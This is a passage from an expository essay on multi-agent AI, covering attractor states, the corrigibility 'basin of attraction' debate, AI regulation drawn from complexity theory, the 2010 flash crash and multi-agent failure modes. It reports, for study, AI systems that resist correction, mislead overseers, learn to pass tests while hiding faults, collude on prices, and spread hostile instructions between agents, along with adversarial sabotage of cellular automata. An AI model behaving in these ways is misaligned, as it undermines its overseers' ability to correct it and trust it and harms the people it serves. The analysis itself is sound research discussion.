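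An agent group could have similar rules. If customer complaints exceeded a limit, the group might change how its agents share work, and keep changing it until complaints fell. But the homeostat settles into any arrangement that keeps its measurements within the limits. A group built the same way would stop changing once complaints fell, whether because it served customers better or because it had made complaining impossible.

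Random search also becomes very slow as the number of parts grows. Suppose each part has an even chance of finding an acceptable setting at each attempt. If the parts can settle separately and keep good settings, each needs two attempts on average. If all of them have to be right at the same moment, four parts need 16 attempts on average and twenty parts need about a million. Ashby used a similar argument to show that large systems can adapt in a reasonable time only if their parts are partly independent. The homeostat could also try bad settings without doing harm, whereas an agent group that handles real money does damage while it searches.

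### Images that regrow

Designers can also train a system to have the attractor they want. A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which updates each cell's state based on its current state and those of its neighbours. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues used a small neural network as the rule and trained it to grow a single cell into a picture, such as a lizard. Each cell held sixteen numbers, four of which set its colour and whether it counted as living tissue. No cell had a map of the picture or information about its own position in it.

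Training the cells only to produce the picture did not make the picture an attractor. When the team ran these automata for longer than in training, some pictures kept growing and others decayed. The team then trained the cells further, starting from finished pictures, which taught them to maintain the picture as well as grow it. These automata could repair some damage but often not all of it. Finally, the team erased patches of the pictures during training, and the automata learned to regrow them. In this case, self-repair had to be trained, with disturbances like those the system would later have to withstand.

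A year later, Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues tried deliberate sabotage in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021). One of their targets was an automaton whose cells form the shape of a handwritten digit and exchange signals until they all give it the same label. The team kept the original cells' rule but replaced a small share of the cells with others that followed a different rule, trained to make the rest give the wrong label. These few cells could make all the others label the digit an eight when it was not. In the lizard, altered cells could make the body change colour or lose its tail.

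The cells repair damage by changing their state in response to their neighbours, and the saboteurs exploited this responsiveness. Making the cells ignore their neighbours would have prevented the sabotage, but also the repair. Recovery from random damage during training is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist an opponent who studies the rule and designs the disturbance. A group of agents that correct one another may recover from a wide range of accidents but a much narrower range of attacks.

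### An AI that wants to be corrected

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for a safe attractor in advanced AI in 2017. He argued that *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, has a broad basin of attraction. A corrigible system does not resist when its overseers shut it down or change its goals, and it does not mislead them about its faults.

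Christiano's argument starts with AI systems that help design their successors. An agent will generally prefer to build other agents that share its own preferences. If those preferences are slightly wrong, the next generation inherits the error and may add new ones. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share its overseer's preferences. It may have only a rough idea of these, but it can still know that the overseer would like that idea to become more accurate. It therefore reports its faults, accepts repairs and helps make a successor that is closer to what the overseer wants. Many different imperfect agents would approach the same state this way. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

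He also thought the first step was fairly easy. An AI system doesn't need to understand human values deeply to predict that a person who presses the off button wants it to stop, or that people dislike being misled. But he treated systems differently if they accept correction only because it serves their own long-term goals. If those goals differ even slightly from the overseer's, the system has a reason to resist correction, and the basin disappears.

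A corrigible system relies partly on people to return it to a safe state, whereas a Hopfield network's weights restore a flipped unit on their own. In Christiano's argument, people have to notice a fault, or understand the system's report of it, and then choose a repair that works. Their ability to do this limits how wide the basin of attraction can be. The argument also covers only one agent and its overseer, and a group of correctable agents may not be correctable as a whole.

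Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI system's only goal because, he argues, any other goal gives it a reason to avoid correction. He too expects a basin of attraction, because an almost corrigible system should help its makers improve it. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, there had been essentially no empirical work on the idea, and no benchmarks or training runs to test it.

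### Doubts about the basin

Some critics doubt that corrigibility avoids the problem of specifying human values. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple examples, a strongly corrigible system has to work out what people value, and that this matters more as its decisions become more powerful and longer-term. Suppose a city asks an AI system to plan its transport for fifty years. The system cannot submit every choice to the council, and how it describes the options will influence what the council chooses. To avoid manipulating the council, it needs some idea of which influences the council would accept. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* asks whether human values have their own basin of attraction, how anyone could find out, and how sure AI builders should be before they rely on one.

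Gillen (2025) makes a more practical objection in the December essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. Gillen treats the basin as an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find what went wrong, fix it and test again. Gillen expects this process to remove every fault that tests can detect and then stop making progress, leaving the most important faults in place.

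He compares the task to building a cargo ship that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builder can test it only on a lake. Leaks and poor steering show up at once, and the builder can fix them. But a ship that passes every test on the lake may still fail in a storm once its bolts have rusted. A good shipbuilder prepares for such dangers by calculating the ocean's forces and testing individual parts against them, which requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

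For an AI system, the lake stands for a period of testing in which it has little power, has learned little since its training and has not yet thought about how to improve itself. The ocean stands for a laboratory where it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and examined its own reasons for acting. Gillen gives human examples of faults that only such changes reveal. A person may not notice a desire until they are able to fulfil it, or may have habits that pleased parents and teachers but that they reject after careful thought.

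A system could seem to have settled into safe behaviour while still containing faults that tests cannot reveal. Suppose a design has 100 faults, of which tests can reveal 90, and each round of testing removes half of the detectable faults that remain. After seven rounds, fewer than one detectable fault is left on average, but the design still has all ten of the faults that tests cannot reveal.

Gillen thinks current training methods make this worse. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train the model on examples of that behaviour until it stops. This may remove the cause or only teach the model to pass the test, and developers often cannot tell which. A corrigible AI system would try to help, but it would have to guess its own future faults, much as the developers do.

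Gillen accepts that better tools for inspecting a model's internals would improve the odds somewhat, but he expects the benefit to level off quickly. He concludes that corrigibility will almost certainly not survive the change in conditions. He bases this estimate on imagining many ways a system could pass every test and still fail later. He acknowledges that this method can exaggerate the danger because it encourages people to invent unlikely faults, though it can also miss faults that nobody thinks of.

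Readers of the essay questioned whether the change would be so sudden. One asked why the AI system could not report problems when it first met them. Gillen replied that people who examine a habit and reject it usually do so at once, with no period of doubt in which to warn anyone. The reader answered that people often lose their religion in stages, with suspicions long before the final break, and Gillen agreed that a gradual change might give overseers a chance to act. Another reader suggested that optimists may think the ocean is not much rougher than the lake, in which case a ship built to twice the necessary strength would be good enough.

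These replies show that the disagreement is about whether developers can keep finding and correcting an AI system's faults as its conditions change. They can if the change is gradual and the faults show early, but if the faults appear only once the system can hide them, the corrections come too late. Gillen's argument does not prove that there is no basin around corrigibility, but it does show that a long run of successful corrections is weak evidence that a system is in one, because a system outside the basin could produce the same run.

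### Where conversations between models end

Language models have provided the first direct evidence of something like attractors in interacting AI systems. In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic described one in the system card, or technical report, for its model Claude Opus 4. Researchers gave two copies of the model minimal instructions and let them talk to each other. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness, and the word appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or empty messages. Anthropic called this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

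In automated tests that gave the model particular tasks or roles, some of them harmful, about 13% of conversations also reached this state within 50 turns. But when the copies could end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, usually with thanks and without the spiritual themes.

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander (2025) compares the conversations to a game in which an AI image generator repeatedly copies its own output until the picture turns into a caricature. A bias too small to notice in one picture builds up over many. If each copy of Claude answers warmth with slightly more warmth, this positive feedback can carry a long conversation to a state that neither copy would reach in its first reply.

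Conversations between copies of later Claude models ended differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third party's summary of similar tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, covers several generations. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the bliss state in 32% of conversations, but models from version 4.5 onwards did not reach it. Opus 4.6 dwindled into exchanges of single emoji in 57% of its conversations. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two copies stayed coherent but went in circles, discussing why they could not end the conversation. Changing the model therefore changes how its conversations end, but nobody may have intended the new end state either.

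### When different models talk to each other

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) tested whether other models have characteristic end states too. They had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, sometimes with a copy of themselves and sometimes with a different model. A program converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar messages had similar numbers. They then subtracted the average for each topic to separate a model's way of talking from the subject.

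When models talked to copies of themselves, their conversations started in a shared region of this space and moved towards a different region for each model. The same happened when Ko and Geiping replaced the supporter and opponent roles with neutral ones, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping's numerical measure of separation is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points, and they treat any value above one as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance already includes the spread of both models, so the value cannot fall below one. Two models with the same distribution of end points would score about two, and four of the eight models listed scored less than that.

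In the mixed debates, the final messages of two different models were on average 23.6% closer together than when each talked to its own copy, so the models influenced each other but stayed distinct. The influence was often unequal. Ko and Geiping measured it on a scale where 0 means a model ended where it usually does with its own copy, and 1 means it ended where its partner usually does. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI, averaged 0.67, while Claude Haiku averaged 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku tends to do, while some other models made their partners more flattering.

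Models also moved in directions that led towards neither partner's usual end state, by about 0.8 of the distance between those end states. A developer who knows how each model behaves with a copy of itself can therefore predict only part of what a mixed pair will do. Unequal influence could be useful if the model most resistant to influence in a group is also the safest, but harmful if that model has a fault.

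Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) studied whether reaching such a state makes a model safer. For *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, they ran five 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven models. Four models, from four companies, entered a spiritual or symbolic state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. One was Claude Sonnet 4.5, although according to the summary of Anthropic's tests, the bliss state had disappeared by that generation. Differing definitions may explain this, since Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted any meditative or highly symbolic conversation, while the summary describes a narrower state of capitalised affirmations and infinity symbols.

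The team then placed a finished conversation before each of 300 harmful requests. Every model that was not already almost perfectly safe gave a larger share of safe answers, and the increase was greater after conversations that had reached the spiritual state. However, those conversations came mostly from different models than the rest, which may explain the difference. A conversation about arithmetic also reduced harmful answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests after talking to its copy. Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn against crediting the spiritual state with the improvement. A long, calm conversation of almost any kind may make some models more careful.

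### Conventions and committed minorities

Larger groups can settle into shared habits as well. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), agents built on language models played a naming game. In each round, two agents chosen at random each picked a word from a short list, gaining points if the words matched and losing points if they did not. No agent could address the whole group, but the group still came to use a single word. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* notes that this could be a word agents were unlikely to choose on their own. Even when individual agents showed no preference between words, the group could strongly favour one.

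Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different word, whatever their partners did. Once this committed minority was large enough, the rest of the group switched to the new convention.

A simplified game shows why there can be a sharp threshold. Suppose a very large group uses the word A, and each ordinary agent says whichever word most of its last five partners used. A committed minority always says B. If the minority makes up 15% of the group, an ordinary agent will occasionally meet three of them in five rounds and say B for a while. The share of agents saying B rises from 15% to about 20% and stays there. If the minority makes up 17%, each agent that switches makes others more likely to switch, until everyone says B. The threshold is about 16.5%, which marks the edge of the old convention's basin of attraction.

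The threshold depends on how much the agents remember. If they simply copied their last partner, even the smallest committed minority would eventually win. If they followed the majority of their last three partners, the threshold would be about 11%. A longer memory makes a convention harder to overturn, whether it is honest billing or overcharging. A regulator could use committed honest agents to end overcharging, but a fraudster could use the same method to spread it. In a market of 10,000 agents that remember five partners, 1,700 accounts would be enough to overturn a convention. Rules that tie each agent to a verified owner, like those Tomašev and colleagues propose, would make it harder for one person to open that many accounts unnoticed.

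## The case for learning regulation from complex systems

Tying every agent to a verified owner would make a market harder to take over without changing how anyone builds agents. Several researchers, who do not expect groups of agents to govern themselves, look to complex systems for more rules of this kind. They ask how governments should regulate a technology whose effects come from many interacting parts, a problem governments already face with epidemics, the climate and finance.

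*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) identifies several features of AI that are typical of complex systems. One is rapid growth. The computing power used to train models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Steady growth is fairly easy to forecast, even when it is fast. A larger model's abilities are harder to forecast, because particular abilities can appear suddenly even though average error falls smoothly as models grow.

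Some of this suddenness comes from tasks in which every step must succeed. If a task has ten steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in 11% of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 60%. A regulator could have anticipated this jump by measuring success at each step instead of only on finished tasks.

Kolt and colleagues also point to feedback. An algorithm that predicts house prices can influence what buyers offer, and the resulting sales then influence its next predictions. Failures can also cascade, as when a power cut stops internet services and this causes further power cuts. AI systems are prone to cascades because many products share a few underlying models, so a small defect in one model can appear in every product built on it. Together, feedback and cascades make rare but very large losses more likely.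 The danger depends heavily on how closely a system is connected to others, and Kolt and colleagues expect less severe risks from AI that works in a closed environment.

### When to act, and on how much evidence

Their first principle is that regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale. If a widely used share-trading tool has a flaw, regulators may have to step in before most of the harm has happened, and their measures have to reach every firm that uses the tool. The case for drastic action can weaken as evidence accumulates. For example, closing a border works best before an epidemic has crossed it, when officials know least about the disease.

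The second principle is that rules should adapt. Kolt and colleagues borrow this from environmental policy, where managers revise a measure as they learn its effects. The EU AI Act, for instance, includes procedures for changing its list of high-risk uses, but does not specify what evidence would justify a change. Kolt and colleagues consider leaving this open an advantage on balance, since nobody can list every contingency beforehand. But adaptable rules may be easy to abandon. The US executive order on AI safety of October 2023 gave agencies wide discretion, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

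The third principle is about how much risk should trigger action. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from testers who have tried to make a model do something dangerous. They reason that the harm from delay can multiply, while the burden of precaution only adds up.

How fast a fault spreads can determine whether a regulator should act before confirming it. Suppose a suspected fault in an AI tool would double the number of affected firms every day, at a cost of 1,000 per firm. It would have reached eight firms by day three and 1,024 by day ten, the earliest the regulator can confirm it. Suspending the tool costs its users 50,000 a day, so acting on day three instead of day ten costs 350,000 and, if the fault is real, saves 1,016,000. On average, this is worthwhile if the fault is at least about 34% likely to be real,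 or about 6% if confirmation takes three days longer. If the fault spread to only ten more firms a day, seven days of suspension would save 70,000 and would not be worth the cost even if the fault were certain.

A regulator who used the lower threshold, acting whenever the risk was 6%, would be wrong roughly fifteen times in sixteen, and firms might stop cooperating. Early rules can also cause harm that compounds. If only large companies can afford to comply, they gain customers and so have more money to comply with the next rule, which reduces competition further.

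### Rules that people and agents adapt to

Acting in time may not be enough if those affected change their behaviour in response. In a 2023 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that this makes complex systems hard to control. A new highway attracts drivers until it is as congested as the old one. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people took fewer precautions when cases fell and more when they rose, which cancelled much of the effect of official policies.

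Steinhardt drew lessons mainly for training AI. He advised developers to start with strong oversight instead of improving it gradually, because a model that learned to fool weak overseers could refine its deception as they improved. Bacteria evolve resistance in a similar way when a dose of antibiotics is too low to kill them all. This is a problem for adaptive regulation, because a regulator who starts with weak rules and tightens them a little each year may teach agents, or their owners, to evade each new version. Starting with strict rules and relaxing them as evidence comes in avoids this, although it delays useful services.

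In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside applied the same outlook to the organisations that build AI. They argued that accidents often have no single root cause, and that factors such as safety culture can matter as much as a technical fault. They also argued that a large safe system usually grows out of a small safe one. This suggests opening a market of agents to a few at first and expanding it only while it works well, since adding safeguards once it is large may be much harder.

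Ashby, who built the homeostat, supplied an argument about how many responses a regulator needs. His *law of requisite variety*, from 1956, applies when any one response turns different disturbances into different outcomes. Each response can then bring at most one disturbance to the outcome the regulator wants. With three responses and nine disturbances, at least six disturbances must end some other way, and there will be at least three different outcomes overall. In general,

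number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

If AI agents can go wrong in 300 ways that each need a different remedy, a regulator that can only warn, fine or ban can deal with at most three of them. Ten specialist supervisors with thirty remedies each might cover them all. They would also have the local knowledge that Hayek argued central planners lack. A hospital's supervisor would know how to withdraw a faulty diagnostic agent without disrupting treatment, and a bank's would know how to reverse an agent's payments.

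The law sets a minimum number of responses but does not specify who should hold them. One central agency with 300 remedies would satisfy it too, and ten supervisors could fail if they misread the fault or undid one another's work. Regulators can also reduce the number of disturbances, for example by requiring agents to use a few standard contracts. Sometimes one response works for many disturbances, whatever caused them, and briefly stopping everything may be such a response.

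### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known test of an automatic stop took place in the US financial markets. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes how share indices already down more than 4% that day fell another 5–6% in minutes and then rebounded.

At 2:32 that afternoon, an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

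High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts. They then began selling, often to one another, so the same contracts changed hands repeatedly. This raised the trading volume without bringing in many new buyers, and the company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Investors reducing their holdings had sold about 80,000 in total, while those increasing theirs had bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The company's program kept selling until 2:51, while the price was rising, so its orders alone cannot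 explain the fall, and they lowered the price far more when few buyers were left.

Some individual shares kept falling as E-minis recovered. Many trading firms had paused their programs or withdrawn from the market, so some orders could be filled only at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that nobody expected to trade at. Shares in some large companies sold for a cent each. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from recent values.

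Economists who studied the trading records found that high-frequency traders behaved as prices fell much as they had on the previous three days. The official inquiry found no market manipulation. Drum (2010) thought this made matters worse, because regulators can watch for manipulation, whereas this crash began with one firm's large but legal order.

The effect of the pause itself is uncertain. According to SEC (2010) slides, the rebound began at the pause, but by then prices had fallen far enough to attract buyers who might have come anyway. The regulators concluded that a pause can give people time to reconsider their strategies and reset their programs.

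In June 2010 the SEC approved a wider safeguard, which required exchanges to stop trading in a share for five minutes across all US markets if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). The SEC banned stub quotes later that year. In 2012 it approved a system to replace the 2010 halts. This system blocks trades outside a price band that moves with the market, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

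A badly designed trading halt can make a fall in share prices worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when its main share index moved 5%, and closed the market for the rest of the day at 7%. The two thresholds were so close that investors rushed to sell after the pause, before the market could close. It closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

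### What carries over to agents

An agent market could suffer a similar crash, in which every agent follows its instructions but their responses to one another cause the damage. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for such cases, but these would have to cover every platform the agents use. Otherwise, activity could continue on the other platforms, as trading did in individual shares. Good records matter too, since regulators took nearly five months to publish their findings on the crash even though exchanges had logged every trade.

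The comparison is weaker in other respects. An exchange can use price as a simple measure of trouble, and it has the authority to stop all trading in its own products. A group of agents that write software, answer customers and send payments has no single measure of trouble. Its members may also work through services that no exchange controls.

The harm may be harder to undo as well. Exchanges could cancel absurd trades and buyers could return at sensible prices, but pausing agents cannot retrieve a leaked medical record. Stopping can also cause damage. A five-second pause in trading doesn't change what a share is, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's appointments may leave some patients booked twice and others not at all. Agents would need safe stopping points, and someone would have to test stopping them there.

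### Models, systems or groups

A regulator can order a halt only if it has legal authority over someone who can carry it out. This is difficult if the law covers only individual agents and their owners. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that policy should pay as much attention to the environment in which agents meet as to the agents themselves. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, and only the ten that carry on have anything to sell that afternoon. If nobody penalises the ten, more boats will ignore the next warning.

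Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of interacting agents whose collective behaviour would be unpredictable even if each agent were aligned. They give two reasons to expect such swarms. Aligned agents may not be aligned as a group, and in practice some agents will always be misaligned or built to ignore the rules. The boat example illustrates the second reason better, since the trouble starts with ten captains who behave badly. Fines would be an ordinary remedy, but only if a harbourmaster could impose them on every boat.

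The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes nobody responsible for the overall behaviour of a group of agents from different companies. It places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models and on those that supply or use AI systems. A model is a trained component, such as a language model, and a system is a working product built around it. If one company sells a team of agents as a single product, the team probably counts as one system. If agents from forty companies meet on a travel website, each remains part of a separate system with its own supplier and user.

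Kolt and colleagues criticise the Act for defining systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harms, which they say largely ignores unpredictable cascades. This is somewhat too harsh, because the full definition also requires that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". But it ties the risk to the capabilities of particular models, and would not clearly cover a cascade among many ordinary models.

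Other parts of the Act do deal with interaction. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interacting with people or other systems. Article 72 requires suppliers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. The 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers of the most capable models to consider whether a model tends to collude or conflict with others. But each supplier still examines interaction from the position of its own product, so forty suppliers could all do this properly without any of them testing the forty products together.

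Franklin and Rachman (October 2026), in *Q&A*, introduced an interview with the philosopher Christian List by noting that laws deal with individuals or organisations, so it is unclear how they would treat a swarm. List helped develop the idea of *group agency*, that a company or a state is best understood as an agent with goals of its own. This idea fits the suggestion by Tomašev and colleagues that regulators could hold a group liable much like a company. But a company has assets that a court can seize and directors who can give orders. A group that formed by chance on a travel website has neither, and many of its members may be gone by the time a court hears the case.

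### Harm that no single agent caused

Suppose that 1,000 AI travel agents each check a small hotel's website twice a second, and the site can handle 1,500 requests a second. The site crashes, and the hotel loses 200,000 in bookings. Removing any one agent would still have left 1,998 requests a second, so each agent's owner can truthfully say that the site would have crashed anyway. A court that asks whether the harm would have happened without a particular defendant would find nobody responsible.

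EU product liability rules help with part of this problem. The revised directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people may connect to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. But the victim still has to establish, with some help from legal presumptions, that each company supplied a defective product. The directive covers injury, damage to property and lost personal data, but not lost business, so the hotel would have to rely on national law.

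Courts could instead divide the loss by contribution. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California let victims of a harmful drug claim from its manufacturers according to their market shares, because the victims could not identify whose pills had harmed them. By this method, a company whose agents sent 15% of the requests would pay 30,000 of the hotel's 200,000 loss. If 30% of the requests came from untraceable agents, the hotel could not recover 60,000. Holding every traceable company liable for the full amount would protect the hotel better, but the company that sent 15% might have to pay all 200,000 and try to recover the rest from the others.

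Another option is to make whoever brought the agents together pay first. The Russian news report *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), on the patchwork AGI proposal, lists this organiser among the parties who might be held responsible for a group, along with the model's developer, the operator and the agent's owner. A platform that expected to pay for crashes would have a reason to limit how often agents could check a site. This works only where there is an organiser, and on the open web there may be none. The same report says the researchers acknowledge that identifiers for agents can be copied or forged.

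Some harm looks like ordinary trade, and its victims may not know that they have lost anything. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, points out that a person who authorises an agent to bargain is bound by each deal it makes, but nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that develop from thousands of such deals. In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents trade belongings for 69 of its employees, and in some runs it randomly gave each person either a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger agents got better prices. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. People with weaker agents rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as everyone else did, so a regulator who waited for complaints would have received few.

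Baronchelli doubts that one authority will end up governing such markets. He expects a few large platforms to control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between the platforms. He prefers an arrangement like that of existing markets, in which different institutions hold different powers, and judges it by whether a person who has been harmed can reach someone with the authority to put things right. In the hotel's case, the arrangement could fail this test even if every travel company had a complaints department, because no company could slow down the others' agents.

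### Which rules depend on the idea of complexity

Many proposals in this field would make sense without any theory of complex systems. One reader of Steinhardt's essay objected that its main claim was partly circular, since people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand and control. The working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) favours the approach but admits that writers often use "complexity" merely as a label for difficulty, scale or uncertainty.

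Paz's own proposals show how hard it is to do better. He argues that fixed risk categories encourage firms to design products around them, which moves harm elsewhere, and that a low-risk model can become dangerous as part of a larger process. So he wants regulators to map how firms, users and AI systems affect one another, and to simulate a policy before adopting it. His warning about evasion is reasonable, but tax authorities have dealt with evasion for centuries without complexity theory. A company also cannot tell from an instruction to map the system what it must do to comply.

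Other recommendations would change if the parts did not interact. Testing agents in groups as well as singly would waste money if a group's behaviour were just the sum of its members' behaviour. Regulators would have less reason to limit how many hospitals may rely on the same model if one hospital's failure did not affect the others. They would need stronger evidence before suspending a product, because delay would do less harm. They could also give each platform its own emergency stop without linking the stops together.

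These recommendations can become rules because they are based on quantities a regulator can measure, such as how fast a fault spreads or what share of a service depends on one model. They can also justify lighter regulation. For example, a regulator has no reason to act on weak evidence or require group tests for an agent that sorts one museum's archive and has no connection to other systems, however complicated the agent is internally.

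## The case against relying on self-organisation

A regulator can apply such rules without assuming that a group of agents will stabilise itself. Supporters of *distributed designs*, which spread abilities and decisions over many limited agents instead of giving them to one, often assume something similar, citing ecosystems and markets as evidence. Critics answer that the comparison is weak, that interaction among agents creates its own dangers, and that the number of agents may soon shrink.

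### What the survivors leave out

The argument against the comparison has four steps.

1. The ecosystems and markets that people can observe today are the ones that have lasted. Many others collapsed.
2. Those that lasted often did so at the expense of their members.
3. Their feedback holds populations or prices within limits. It has no tendency to hold human welfare steady.
4. Their long survival is therefore weak evidence that a new group of agents would last, and weaker evidence that people would be better off if it did.

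Studying only the markets that survive can make markets seem much more robust than they are. Suppose 1,000 new markets open, of which 100 are robust and 900 are fragile, and each year 0.5% of the robust markets and 10% of the fragile ones fail. After fifty years, about 78 robust markets and five fragile ones remain, so someone studying the survivors would conclude that 94% of markets are robust. But a new market, like those in the original thousand, has only a 10% chance of being robust.

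Lions illustrate the second step. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness without young cubs is readier to mate. By one estimate this causes a quarter of all cub deaths, yet the species persists. Similarly, a market can supply a town with bread for a century while one baker after another goes bankrupt. A hospital that depends on a particular agent gains little from a stable market if that agent fails.

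On the third step, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that natural selection favours reproduction and supports an animal's wellbeing only indirectly. Pain helps animals avoid injury, and pleasure in eating keeps them fed, so both spread. If suffering does not reduce reproduction, selection does not remove it. Markets have no built-in ethical limits either, and human trafficking continues because some people will pay for it.

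Designers of agent markets can reply that they do not intend to copy nature. Miller and Drexler rejected ecosystems as a model for much the same reason that critics do, and Tomašev and colleagues want to test market designs first in narrow uses, where a bad design would do little damage. This is a good answer, but it means the designers can no longer rely on much of the original evidence for self-organisation. They have to support each design with tests of that design, and somebody has to write and enforce rules to protect human welfare.

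### Three ways for a group to fail

Even under good rules, agents will react to one another. Critics who see this as the main danger argue as follows.

1. Developers mostly test AI systems singly, although people will use them in groups.
2. Some failures arise only when agents interact, so tests on single agents cannot reveal them.
3. Competition favours whatever wins, and human oversight often slows a company or an agent down.
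4. As AI systems replace people's work, the economy loses one of its main reasons for serving people.
5. An economy of AI systems could therefore be stable and bad for people.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the first two steps. It distinguishes three kinds of failure according to the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

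*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. In a driving experiment, experimenters trained one language model to follow the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another to pull over to the left, a rule they took from Indian practice. Both rules are meant to let the vehicle through, but together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in two of 40. Because the experimenters deliberately gave the models conflicting rules, the result shows that two sensible rules can be dangerous together, but not how often this would happen on real roads.

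Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* broadly, to mean that agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later. Suppose a town has 20 restaurants with 30 tables each, and 400 parties want dinner. The 600 tables are enough for everyone, but if each assistant books one at every restaurant, the first 30 parties take them all and the other 370 find nothing, even though every assistant has served its owner faithfully. In laboratory experiments, groups of language models have also exhausted shared resources.

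*Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition. Adaptive pricing software became widespread at German petrol stations in 2017. One study found that adopting it raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. If a station had been earning 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add just over 2 cents to the price. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the software learned to collude, though margins alone do not show how.

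Progress in AI may affect these failures differently. Agents that communicate better should miscoordinate less. In conflict and collusion, however, the agents' goals are at odds with the result people want, so more capable agents may make matters worse. Aligning each agent with its owner does not remove the problem, because owners' interests also conflict.

Hammond and colleagues also identify seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of the three failures and often overlap.

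| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others cannot verify | A buyer's agent distrusts an honest seller, and a good used car goes unsold |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links alters the whole group | One false claim passes from agent to agent |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad behaviour | Customers choose the agent that bluffs most successfully |
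| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another | In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both asked $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or cannot withdraw a mistaken threat | An automatic system retaliates after a false alarm |
| Emergent agency | A combination of harmless parts gains new goals or abilities | Several specialists together complete a dangerous task that none could do alone |
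| Multi-agent security | Groups offer new targets and new means of attack | A hostile instruction spreads through agents' messages |

The taxonomy identifies where problems could arise but does not estimate how often they will. Hammond and colleagues say they almost entirely neglect the possible benefits of agent groups, including greater robustness and wider sharing of AI's advantages.

### Production without people

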